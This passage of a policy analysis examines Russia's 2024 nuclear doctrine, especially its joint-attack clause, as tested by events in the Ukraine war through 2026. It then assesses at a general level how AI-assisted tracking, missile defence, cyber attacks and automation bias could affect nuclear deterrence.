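Paragraph 11 alone does not give Russia grounds for nuclear use. The conditions for use are in paragraphs 18 and 19, and neither refers to joint attacks. Savenko writes that the clause concerns how Russia assesses a state's part in an aggression, so judging a particular episode requires evidence of both that part and the seriousness of the threat. On the day of publication, *FACTBOX*, from the state news agency TASS, similarly presented the clause as an example of how Russia had widened the category of states subject to nuclear deterrence, and separately listed the new situations that allow nuclear use.

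If Ukrainian soldiers with American rifles raided a Russian border village and left by evening, paragraph 11 would make this a joint attack by Ukraine and the United States. The raid would still not be a ground for nuclear use, because a few hours in one village would not critically threaten Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. If a Ukrainian army with American weapons and intelligence were about to seize a large Russian region, Russia could plausibly claim a critical threat under 19d, and paragraph 11 would then let it treat the United States as one of the attackers. Paragraph 11 therefore affects whom Russia might hit in response, which paragraphs 18 and 19 do not specify.

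The clause might also affect the nuclear threshold indirectly. Russian leaders have to judge whether a threat is critical, and a border incursion could look more dangerous to them if they see it as the work of a nuclear superpower rather than Ukraine alone. The text neither requires nor rules out this reasoning.

Russian officials have not always kept the two steps apart. On 19 November 2024, according to quotations that the Belfer Center collected, Medvedev said that the use of NATO missiles against Russia could now qualify as an attack by the bloc. He then immediately claimed a right to strike Kyiv and NATO's main facilities with weapons of mass destruction, without saying which ground for nuclear use had been met. Peskov was more careful. When reporters asked him that day whether a Ukrainian attack with longer-range American missiles could trigger a nuclear response, he said yes, but pointed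 to the provision on critical threats. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov hoped that the West would read the doctrine "in all its fullness and interconnectedness", and paragraph 11 is best read that way, together with the other provisions.

In a later interview with the newspaper Vedomosti, apparently from September 2026, Medvedev kept closer to the doctrine's text. He restated the clause, then cited Russia's right to answer "a critical threat to its sovereignty", and said the head of state would make the final decision. As Interfax quoted him, he named only Russia and Belarus as the countries under protection. Paragraph 11 covers all of Russia's allies, while the ground in 19d covers only Russia and Belarus.

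### What counts as support

The text sets no minimum for "support" and does not require it to have contributed to a particular attack. Weapons are the most obvious form of support. Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who writes on military affairs, said in November 2024 that paragraph 11 "fully applies" to the American decision on long-range missiles. Intelligence, targeting data, training, money and software also fit the ordinary meaning of "support".

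Moscow had already argued that some of this help goes beyond support. On 12 September 2024 Putin told a television reporter that Ukraine could not use Western long-range missiles without satellite intelligence from NATO countries, and that only NATO personnel could enter the flight assignments. He argued that Western governments would therefore be taking a direct part in the war. If his account of how the missiles work is correct, the data and programming matter more than the hardware, because they involve the nuclear state in each launch, with knowledge of the target that a supplier of missiles may not have.

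Software is harder to classify as support. A program that sorts satellite images or plans routes around air defences could help with hundreds of strikes without its maker knowing about any of them. The maker may also be a private company, but paragraph 11 requires the support of a nuclear state, and the Fundamentals have no rule for when a government is responsible for what its companies sell.

If any kind of help from a nuclear state is enough, the clause has covered Ukraine's operations against Russia since Putin signed it, because the United States and Britain were already sending weapons. Moscow has not acted on such a broad reading. The Russian broadcaster Vesti's report on Medvedev's article contains only one statement on this point, in which Putin reserved Russia's whole arsenal for "direct aggression" by the combined forces of the West. The word "direct" would be unnecessary if arming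 Ukraine already counted as aggression for this purpose.

### The 1995 assurance

The clause has precedents from the 1990s. Liang and Mutalov noted that it closely mirrors an exception in Russia's 1995 *negative security assurance*, a promise not to use nuclear weapons against members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that have none. The promise lapses if such a country carries out an attack "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state". The Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, under which Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, contains a similar exception.

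For thirty years, then, Russia had reserved the freedom to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country that attacked it alongside a nuclear power. The 1995 exception concerned the non-nuclear country, which could lose its protection by joining such an attack. The 2024 clause also exposes the nuclear power by treating it as a party to the non-nuclear country's actions.

The clause also requires a looser connection between the two states. Attacking "in association or alliance" means acting together, probably with some common plan, whereas a state can support another's attack by selling it ammunition. American help to Ukraine clearly qualifies as support, but the two countries have no alliance, and it is debatable whether they are "in association".

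Neither text commits Russia to using nuclear weapons. A country loses an assurance when the 1995 promise lapses, and Russia considers a country an attacker when the 2024 clause applies, but Moscow must still decide whether to respond.

### The missile dispute of 2024

Putin proposed the clause on 25 September 2024, while Washington was considering Ukraine's request to fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Most observers immediately linked the two. An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Putin lowers threshold of nuclear response*, described the threat as clearly aimed at discouraging the West from giving permission. A Reuters report in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2024) called the revision the Kremlin's answer to the American and British deliberations.

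Russian officials had already announced a revision. Ryabkov said on 1 September that Russia would change the doctrine based on an analysis of recent conflicts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Putin suggests changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine*. Peskov told TASS that the Security Council's conference on nuclear deterrence had not met for more than a year before Putin convened it to present the changes.

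Both accounts can be true. The dispute over missiles explains the joint-attack clause and the timing. It does not explain why the drafters added large exercises or the isolation of Russian territory to the list of dangers, but a longer review does. Podvig, writing on the day of the decree, thought that the changes had been under way for some time and that Moscow had chosen the date to show disapproval of the American decision. Peskov made a similar point in public when asked why the update was necessary, citing the American decision to allow the use of American-made weapons against Russia as the most striking example of the new situation.

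The clause's wording barely changed between September and November. DW's *Russia* (2024) quoted the version in Putin's speech, which covered aggression against Russia. The final text added Russia's allies.

The clause failed almost immediately as an attempt to stop the missile strikes. President Joe Biden gave permission for them in mid-November, and on 19 November, the date of the decree, Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles at a target in Russia's Bryansk region. Sam Greene thought both sides had managed escalation carefully. In his view, Biden had made clear that permission was only a matter of time, and Putin had decided in advance to respond with a revised document.

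### Missile strikes and the Oreshnik

The Bryansk strike was the first test of the new text, and on a literal reading it met one of the conditions for nuclear use. ATACMS is a ballistic missile, and paragraph 19a, unchanged since 2020, covers any launch of ballistic missiles against Russian territory, whatever their range or payload.

Yet Peskov cited the critical-threat provision, not 19a. The most likely reason is that the Kremlin understands 19a as a rule about missiles that might be carrying nuclear warheads towards Moscow or Russia's missile fields, and does not seriously apply it to a few short-range missiles aimed at an ammunition depot. If so, Russia's threshold is higher in practice than in its written doctrine, at least in this respect.

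Ukraine fired British Storm Shadow cruise missiles at the Kursk region on 20 November. The next day Russia launched the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and Moscow notified Washington about half an hour before the launch. In a televised address that evening, Putin presented the launch as a response to the American and British missiles. He also claimed a right to strike military sites in countries that allow Ukraine to use their weapons against Russia.

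His claim followed the logic of paragraph 11 by treating the suppliers as parties to the attack, but it concerned retaliation in general, not nuclear weapons. The Oreshnik hit Ukraine, not a supplier, although Podvig had thought it quite possible that Russia would take some escalatory steps outside Ukraine. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute had correctly told the Associated Press that the strikes "certainly will not" bring a nuclear response.

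### Kursk

Besides damaging targets in Russia with the missiles, Ukraine held Russian land in Kursk. Its troops had entered the region in August 2024 and still occupied part of it when Putin signed the new Fundamentals. For several months, a foreign army equipped by nuclear states was on undisputed Russian territory while Russian policy allowed nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that posed a critical threat to territorial integrity. This episode came closer than any other to meeting that condition.

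Russia fought back with conventional forces and North Korean troops. In late April 2025 its General Staff announced that it had retaken the whole region, but Kyiv disputed this. In an interview published on 4 May, Putin said that there had been "no need" to use nuclear weapons in the war and that he hoped there would be none. Savenko reports that Putin said Russia had enough forces and means to achieve its goals without nuclear weapons.

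Andrei Pinchuk, a colonel who wrote for the nationalist outlet Tsargrad, argued that the fighting in Kursk and the strikes on Russian military infrastructure had given Moscow grounds to consider nuclear use. Savenko treats this as Pinchuk's own interpretation, because the Russian leadership had publicly described the situation differently.

Putin said that nuclear weapons had been unnecessary, but he did not deny that a ground for using them existed. Losing territory is less threatening if Russia expects to retake it with conventional forces, so the state of those forces probably affects what its leaders regard as critical. With a weaker army, they might have judged the loss of the same villages differently.

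### The attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones. It had smuggled them into Russia in lorries and launched them near the runways, in one case in Siberia, thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly half of those destroyed. Many of the aircraft hit were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

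This was an attack on Russia's nuclear forces, and one might expect it to have met one of the grounds easily. In fact it fits them poorly:

- Paragraph 19c protects only sites on which Russia's nuclear response depends. Bombers belong to the nuclear forces under paragraph 17, but Russia could still have retaliated with its land-based and submarine missiles. Whether a bomber base is a site of this kind is open to argument.
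- Paragraph 19e applies once a massive launch crosses the Russian border. These drones crossed the border in lorries and took off inside Russia.
- Paragraph 19d would require the loss of the aircraft to threaten Russia's sovereignty or territory critically, which is hard to claim for a raid that took no land.

The joint-attack clause was also difficult to apply. Kyiv said the operation was entirely its own, and the White House said it had received no warning. Moscow could still have argued that years of American intelligence and money amounted to support, since paragraph 11 does not require help with the specific attack. Instead, it responded with large conventional missile and drone strikes on Ukraine.

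Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, argues that small, intermittent raids of this kind show that bombers at fixed bases are vulnerable, and may make Russian leaders fear that their deterrent is slowly losing its ability to survive. He accepts that such raids are not the surprise first strike that nuclear planners have traditionally feared, but he thinks Moscow could come to see the accumulated damage as justifying the risks of a preventive nuclear attack on a non-nuclear enemy. The Fundamentals have no provision for adding up damage over time. Each condition in paragraph 19 refers to an event, so a series of raids could weaken the bomber force considerably without any one of them meeting a condition.

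Six weeks after the raid, on 16 July 2025, reporters asked Peskov whether the provision on joint attacks still applied. "The nuclear doctrine remains in force, and consequently, all its provisions apply," he said, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia warns nuclear doctrine applies to supported aggression, urges Ukraine negotiations* (2025). He also called nuclear use an extreme measure for protecting national sovereignty. At the same briefing he welcomed Germany's decision not to send Ukraine its Taurus cruise missiles as a sign that "vestiges of reason" remained in Europe.

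### Medvedev's article

Medvedev's article "State Sovereignty and Nuclear Weapons", published in the Moscow Journal of International Law on 23 November 2026, is the fullest official commentary since 2024 on the grounds for nuclear use, and also the most confusing. Much of it is a legal essay on sovereignty, Iran and the NPT. According to Vedomosti, the warnings to Ukraine are in an expanded version on Medvedev's website, and the passage on a pre-emptive strike, which made most of the headlines, is in a footnote.

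Medvedev starts from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court said it could not conclude definitively whether nuclear use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. In the extracts that Kommersant printed, Medvedev infers from this that international law does not prohibit nuclear use in such a case, and he sees no need for explicit confirmation that it is lawful. Savenko notes that the same opinion found nuclear use generally contrary to the law of armed conflict, and that the court left the extreme case open and did not permit nuclear use in it.

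According to a summary in the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, Medvedev goes further and says that each nuclear power decides for itself which cases are exceptional, based on its own ideas about proportionality. This is hard to reconcile with another passage of his article, where he writes that the decree of November 2024 establishes the conditions for Russian nuclear use "directly and unambiguously".

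Press accounts differ on whether Medvedev claims that the Fundamentals already permit a pre-emptive strike. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea quoted his statement that they in effect permit one but left out his concession that they do not directly provide for preventive use. NDTV Profit's *Russia's Nuclear Warning* (2026) kept the concession. The state agency TASS omitted it from its short report but included it in its longer selection of quotations, *NATO, Ukraine creating threats to nuclear security, NPT*. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal wrongly reported Medvedev as saying that Ukraine and NATO had already crossed the threshold for a preventive strike. In Kommersant's extracts, he says that they had "formally" created situations covered by the conditions in paragraph 19, and he discusses preventive use separately.

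He says both that the Fundamentals allow preventive use and that they do not. His claim that they in effect allow it is an inference he draws by rearranging the decree's text.

One of Medvedev's examples is the open or secret supply of Western nuclear weapons to Kyiv, which he says could force Russia into a pre-emptive decision. Paragraph 15e lists the deployment of nuclear weapons in non-nuclear states as a danger, but no ground in paragraph 19 covers it. His other example, a mass air attack that leads to a catastrophe, combines an attack like the one in 19e with a catastrophe from 15h, the danger concerning environmentally hazardous facilities.

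He restates his conclusion with two triggers: a threat to the very existence of the state, or "unacceptable damage" to Russia. The first is the old threshold from the 2020 text. Paragraph 13 of the current text uses "unacceptable damage" to mean the damage that Russia must be able to inflict on an adversary. His Russian sentence also describes the damage as having already happened, so a strike in response would be retaliatory, not preventive.

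Medvedev calls the American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 illegal. He argues that the UN Charter permits self-defence only against an armed attack, and that a long conflict or failed negotiations cannot substitute for one. A Russian nuclear strike to stop a delivery of weapons to Kyiv would fail the same test. He defends Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a preventive measure against a direct threat of war, but does not allow Washington the same excuse.

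The article does not change Russian policy, since only the president can do that. According to 24 Kanal, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, believes the Kremlin regularly uses Medvedev to spread nuclear threats as part of a coordinated effort to frighten Western governments into restricting Ukrainian strikes. Medvedev's record gives this some support, since in May 2026 he threatened attacks on nuclear power stations in Ukraine and in NATO countries.

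Putin had meanwhile taken a milder public line. According to Savenko, Putin called in October 2026 for nuclear use to be avoided. On 19 November, four days before Medvedev's article appeared, he met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg reports that the three agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. Putin and Medvedev, his deputy on the Security Council, may have deliberately divided the roles, with Putin reassuring Beijing and Washington while Medvedev threatened Kyiv. Or Medvedev may have been speaking largely for himself.

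### Bluff or an unmet threshold

According to Stulberg, Russia had made well over a hundred nuclear threats between the start of the full-scale invasion and July 2026. It had carried out none of them. One explanation is that the joint-attack clause and the lower threshold are a bluff. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists saw the 2024 revision as "an almost desperate effort to be taken seriously", and Bunn called it a signalling exercise meant to frighten Western publics. The other explanation is that Russia means what it wrote, but nothing has yet met the threshold.

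The second explanation is wrong if taken literally, because the ATACMS launches met 19a as Russia wrote it, and Medvedev concedes that formally such situations had already occurred. The explanation works better if the real threshold is necessity. Paragraph 5 calls nuclear use an extreme and compelled measure, Putin said in 2025 that there had been no need for it, and Medvedev wrote in 2026 that there was no "direct necessity". On this view, paragraph 19 lists the situations in which the president may consider nuclear use, and his decision then depends on whether Russia can get what it wants by other means, which it has been able to do so far.

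This fits what Russian leaders say, but a government that was bluffing would also say, after each crossed red line, that using nuclear weapons had not been necessary.

There is good evidence that Moscow was bluffing when its threats were specific. Putin and his officials warned against strikes with American missiles, Ukraine carried them out, and the nuclear response that Medvedev had described did not follow. Western governments can reasonably discount threats of that type. The evidence is weaker for more extreme situations, because none has occurred. Kursk was a limited incursion that Russia could contain, and the bomber raid left most of its nuclear forces intact. Russia's conduct in these cases is a poor guide to what it would do if its army were collapsing or if it believed that its nuclear forces were about to become useless. Reports that Putin considered using nuclear weapons in late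 2022, during the Ukrainian counteroffensive, also suggest that the threats are not merely a bluff.

A third possibility is that Russia's leaders thought nuclear use might be justified but held back because of the diplomatic consequences. Savenko points to public statements from two countries whose goodwill Moscow needs. In October 2022 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to the nuclear option, and in February 2023 China's foreign ministry said that using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them were both inadmissible. How either country would have reacted to actual use is unknown, but the prospect of losing their goodwill could restrain a government whatever its doctrine permits.

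A threat can also have effects without being carried out. Stulberg describes how fear of a Russian nuclear detonation in 2022 made Western governments cautious, and how critics later blamed them for delaying vital military aid to Kyiv. The clause did not prevent the missile strikes, but it may have made some governments slower to allow further weapons. Peskov was pleased that Germany refused to send Taurus missiles, but that does not show that the clause caused the refusal.

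The best explanation of the two years since the revision seems to be that Russia would use nuclear weapons only if it judged them necessary, and that many of its more specific threats were bluff. This is less reassuring for Western governments than the theory that all the threats are bluff. Stulberg argues that confidence in the hollowness of Putin's threats formed when Russia's position was stronger, and that battlefield setbacks and deeper Ukrainian strikes have since tested it. Putin said in May 2025 that Russia's non-nuclear forces were sufficient, but they could become insufficient without any change to the doctrine's text.

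## How AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent

The war in Ukraine has tested Russia's army and some of its bombers, but not the missiles and submarines that carry most of its deployed nuclear warheads. To disarm Russia, an attacker would have to find those weapons, destroy them before their crews could fire, and stop any that survived. AI could help with all three tasks. It could also leave Russian leaders with less time to decide and worse information, even if nobody was attacking.

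### Strategic stability after New START

The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (June 1990) made strategic stability one goal of future arms talks between Washington and Moscow, to be reached through agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and keep offensive and defensive weapons in a suitable relationship. The statement does not formally define strategic stability. In *Updating the Concept of Strategic Stability*, the Russian arms control scholar Arbatov (2023) treats the removal of first-strike incentives as the definition, which is the narrow sense of the term. He writes that the concept replaced "equality and equal security", the formula of the 1970s talks, which he considers amorphous and subjective. Under the newer test, two unequal arsenals can be stable if neither side would gain by firing first.

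In the statement, the two governments also said they wanted fewer warheads on each missile, because a silo that holds ten warheads is a tempting target, and they gave priority to weapons that are hard to destroy. They wanted to reduce the risk that an "unexpected technological breakthrough" would lead to nuclear war. A sudden American lead in AI would fit that phrase, though the governments can hardly have had today's AI in mind.

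Russians often use "strategic stability" more broadly. An essay in Kommersant argues that the old architecture described a world of two superpowers, and that a new one must take account of cyberspace, outer space, and hypersonic, autonomous and directed-energy weapons. Peskov said on 20 October 2026 that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals in future talks with Washington on strategic stability, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. An American lead in AI harms stability in the narrow sense only if it gives somebody a reason to strike first, but Moscow could call the lead destabilising in the broad sense as soon as it upset the general military balance.

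Since February 2026 no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, expired on 5 February, according to Sobhan's *New START* (2026). President Trump wrote that day that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits, the United States preferred a better agreement that included China, and the two governments were not talking. The American ambassador to NATO said in mid-November that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible,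 according to RIA Novosti.

The treaty also required the two sides to exchange data and admit inspectors. Without those exchanges and inspections, each side knows less about the other's forces, and a government that knows little about a rival's new technology may well assume the worst.

### Finding missiles and submarines

A disarming strike on Russia would almost certainly fail today. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives two reasons: an attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not precise and fast enough to destroy the silos before Russia launches the missiles inside.

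Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that Russia has 324 land-based intercontinental missiles and 13 missile submarines. About two of the submarines are in refit at any time and carry no weapons. The most numerous land-based missile, the Yars, has 204 launchers, some in silos and some on large vehicles. Satellites can photograph the silos, which don't move, so an attacker would mainly have to search for the vehicles and submarines.

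To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker first needs sensors to pick up traces of it. A radar satellite may detect a large metal object through cloud, an infrared camera a warm engine, and an antenna a burst of radio traffic. Each trace is weak evidence by itself, because an ordinary lorry can produce something similar. Software then works out which traces belong to the same vehicle, a step called sensor fusion, and predicts where the vehicle will go before the next satellite passes. Finally, a weapon has to reach that place before the launcher leaves it. AI could help most with the matching and prediction, since human analysts could not study every image and recording in time.

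Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that nuclear forces survive largely because an enemy cannot find and track mobile missiles and submarines for long enough to hit them. Machine learning could in principle help an enemy do this, but they cautioned that a disarming strike needs this information in real time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that a preventive strike would then carry less risk of retaliation. AI Frontiers suggests that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. Both are forecasts, and no state has publicly shown that it can track all of another's mobile launchers or submarines at once.

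A disarming strike would require an attacker to locate all of Russia's mobile launchers at once, which is a very high standard. Suppose Russia had 100 launchers in the field and an attacker knew the position of each with 95% reliability. If the errors were independent, the chance of locating all 100 at once would be about 0.6%. At 99% reliability, it would be only about 37%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a system that is very useful on the battlefield could still be useless for a disarming strike.

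In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale points out that Russian mobile launchers spend peacetime in garrison. An attacker needs no AI to find a launcher in a known shed, so a surprise attack in peacetime would be more promising than one in a crisis, when the launchers had dispersed. But if Russia suddenly sent its launchers into the forests, Washington might think that Russia was preparing to use them.

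Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so navies mainly listen for them. AI could help separate a faint propeller noise from the sounds of shrimp, waves and merchant ships. Horowitz and his co-authors also considered autonomous vessels that could wait outside a port and follow a nuclear-armed submarine out to sea. But neither method overcomes the size of the ocean, and software cannot detect a sound that never reached a microphone. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare describes submarines as small metal tubes scattered hundreds of feet down in a vast ocean. Kristensen and Korda put the range of Russia's submarine-launched missiles at 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres, enough to reach much of the United States from waters near Russia, where the Russian navy can protect the submarines.

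The countermeasures are old and mostly cheap. Crews can move more often, keep radio silence, hide under nets or in tunnels, and set out decoys. AI may make some deception more effective. According to Horowitz and his co-authors, an adversary can craft false data that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or corrupt its training data. In 2019 they knew of no complete remedy. A pattern painted on a roof could therefore matter more than an expensive new missile, though the hiding side would not know whether the pattern worked.

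After Ukrainian raids in 2025 exposed the vulnerability of its bomber bases, Russia dispersed some of its strategic aircraft to remote airfields, according to RBC-Ukraine.

If AI made these cheap measures insufficient, better ones would take a long time to put in place. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and planned to finish it in 2031, while even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. An attacker using AI to speed up its research might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could remove them. The paper is about American forces, but Russia is not much quicker. Its new Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, by Kristensen and Korda's account, and more of its test launches have failed than succeeded.

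### Missile defence

A missile defence has to detect a launch, follow the missile, pick out the real warheads and guide an interceptor into each one. The hardest part for an interceptor that works in space is telling warheads from decoys, because in a vacuum a light balloon travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. AI could look for small differences in how the objects spin, cool or reflect radar. It could also assign interceptors to targets faster than human operators can, and AI-assisted research might make interceptors cheaper.

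Current American missile defences are far too small to stop a full Russian attack. Russia has roughly 1,600 warheads on deployed missiles. The blogger pimpale gives unofficial figures of 44 American interceptors and a 55% success rate. If each interceptor engaged a different warhead, they would stop about 24.

A missile defence that could not stop a full attack could still be useful against the weapons an enemy had left after a first strike. Cold War arms control theorists recognised this. Cameron (2025) describes their case for limiting both weapons that destroy nuclear forces and defences able to absorb a "ragged" retaliation, meaning whatever a badly damaged enemy still managed to fire. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recounts that both superpowers came to see missile defences as a threat to the strategic balance and limited them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United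 States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the same point about AI, that defences need only stop the weapons that survive a first strike. But it also lists ways around those defences, such as delivering nuclear weapons by coastal torpedo or stealth bomber, or smuggling them into the enemy's country in advance. Russia is working on some options of this kind. In October 2025 it tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres, though Kristensen and Korda think it is probably several years from deployment. Russia already has 12 Avangard glide vehicles, which can manoeuvre on the way to their targets, and it can load more warheads on its existing missiles now that no treaty forbids it.

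The defender would need to expand a very complex system, while the attacker could often respond with more warheads or better decoy balloons. This imbalance has favoured the attacker for decades. AI would have to make interception much cheaper, not just more accurate, to change that.

### Cyber attack on command and control

An attacker might not need to destroy missiles if it could stop the order to fire them. To do this through a cyberattack, it would have to get into the command network, learn how it works, and stay hidden until the moment of attack. It could then block the launch order, corrupt the data that missile crews need, or blind the warning system. AI could speed up the search for software flaws and let a small team run many intrusions at once.

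The attack on the Viasat satellite network on 24 February 2022 was a cyber attack carried out as part of a military operation. The Kommersant essay recounts that it disrupted the network's ground equipment in the first hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that malicious software disabled user terminals, including some that Ukrainian air defence units relied on. However, Viasat was a commercial network with thousands of customers, and a nuclear command network has far fewer points where an attacker could get in.

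Government tests show that AI models are rapidly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has reported quick progress in models' ability to attack simulated networks. A model that does well in such a test can find flaws and combine them into a longer attack with little human help. The tests do not measure whether a model could break into an isolated nuclear network. The testers build or choose the target, connect the model to it and know that the task is possible, whereas a nuclear command network has secret equipment and, if its owners are careful, no connection to the internet.

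Isolation is a strong but imperfect defence. The Stuxnet malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 reached computers without an internet connection, probably on USB drives. Engineers have to repair and update isolated systems, which means bringing in new software. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, but they assume that it mainly does support work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and carrying out routine monitoring. Even a maintenance program needs data and updates, which could give an attacker a way in.

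Old technology also protects a deterrent. Lawfare notes that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment, and that even intercontinental missiles can run on technology familiar to engineers of the 1950s. An AI system cannot hack a mechanical switch. Russia also has a second route for the launch order, the Soviet-era semi-automated system Perimetr, and an attacker would have to disable both routes.

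The attacker's greatest difficulty is probably uncertainty about whether the cyber attack would work. It cannot rehearse the attack on the real network without revealing it, and a routine software update could remove its access the day before. If the hidden program failed, the attacker would find out only when Russian missiles launched. A cautious government would not risk its cities by relying on such an attack, although it might use one to improve a first strike it had already decided to make.

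A cyber attack can endanger deterrence even if the attacker has no plan to disarm anyone. The Kommersant essay describes a hypothetical officer in a bunker who sees a fault in a satellite link. The link carries both missile warnings and encrypted messages between headquarters, because separate systems would cost too much. The officer has no instrument that can identify the cause, and only minutes to judge whether it is a software error, hackers, espionage or preparation for a missile strike. An intruder who only wanted to read conventional military messages could cause the same fault. Moscow might then claim, under paragraph 19c, that an adversary had affected a site critical to its nuclear response.

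The officer also would not know who was responsible. The essay describes an attack in early 2026 that looked like ordinary extortion by a criminal group until experts linked its code to Iranian intelligence. Investigating such a case can take weeks, which is longer than a president with a failing warning system can wait.

### Less time and false warnings

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. The whole chain of command, from the first sensor to the missile crews, has to respond within that time. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones shorten this time and make a first strike more likely to succeed. AI adds to the pressure by speeding up conventional war, so leaders may already be struggling to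 keep up when a nuclear warning arrives.

Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that software may offer commanders under pressure a list of responses that leaves out more creative ones. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch, and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a false alarm even as "Missile attack" glowed on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). He later explained that an American first strike with so few missiles made no sense to him, a judgement based on knowledge that was not in the data. A modern AI system might have recognised the cause of the error, sunlight reflected from clouds, but it might also have misread a different, unfamiliar signal with high confidence.

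Later the same year, Soviet forces went to higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed nuclear release. *Out of the Loop Again* attributes this partly to automation bias, since the Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Machines gave cause for alarm in both cases, but the Soviet military acted on it only during Able Archer.

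AI could also make false warnings rarer. *Out of the Loop Again* accepts that it might make early warning more accurate, and Horowitz and his co-authors thought that well-designed automation could give leaders more time. Whether AI makes false warnings more or less common depends on how states use it. Kristensen and Korda write that Russia and the United States require two independent methods, such as satellites and ground radars, to detect an attack before treating it as real. This protects well against a faulty sensor. But if the same AI software processed both streams of data, one flaw could corrupt both, and the officers would believe they had two confirmations.

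An American AI lead could therefore weaken deterrence through Russia's reaction to it. Horowitz (2026) concludes that the more confidence a nuclear state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to integrate AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. A state that fears losing its missiles has more reason to automate their launch. *Against racing to AGI* likewise predicts that states will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs more seriously. Russia could react in these ways if it believed in the American advantage, whether or not that advantage was real.

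In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025, the researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that AI cannot give a state total geopolitical dominance while its rivals keep a secure second strike. A post summarising the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, adds that AI could still lead to arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times.

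Most governments agree that a human should make the decision to launch. The Arms Control Association calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no shared definition of it and no way to enforce it. A president with four minutes to decide and one recommendation on a screen would still satisfy it. The association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and a move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. Longer decision times would help most, but they require forces that can survive an attack, so leaders who doubt that theirs can will be the least willing to wait.

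### How many warheads would get through

Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 Russia had about 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, or 1,596 in all. They stress that such figures are uncertain. RBC-Ukraine reports that Russia has increased its deployed warheads for four years in a row, from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in 2026, counting about 200 at bomber bases. But Kristensen and Korda say much of the latest increase comes from reassessing their own earlier numbers.

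If an American first strike destroyed 90% of the 1,596 missile warheads, about 160 would survive. If missile defences then stopped half of those, about 80 would arrive. If the strike destroyed 99%, about 16 would survive and 8 would get through the same defences. These rates are illustrative, and nobody outside government knows what a real attack would achieve. The last column of the table also assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others.

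| Destroyed in the first strike | Survive | Arrive if defences stop half | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 160 | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 16 | 8 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.6 | 0.8 | About 45% |

Destroying 90% of Russia's warheads would be an extraordinary military achievement, but the attacker would still face 80 nuclear explosions. Raising the share destroyed from 99% to 99.9% requires destroying only 14 more warheads, but it reduces the expected number of explosions from eight to less than one. The warheads on Russia's newer submarine missiles have a yield of about 100 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and eight of them could devastate eight cities. A government would be very unlikely to risk war if it would probably lose eight cities, but it might do so if the enemy probably could not retaliate at all.

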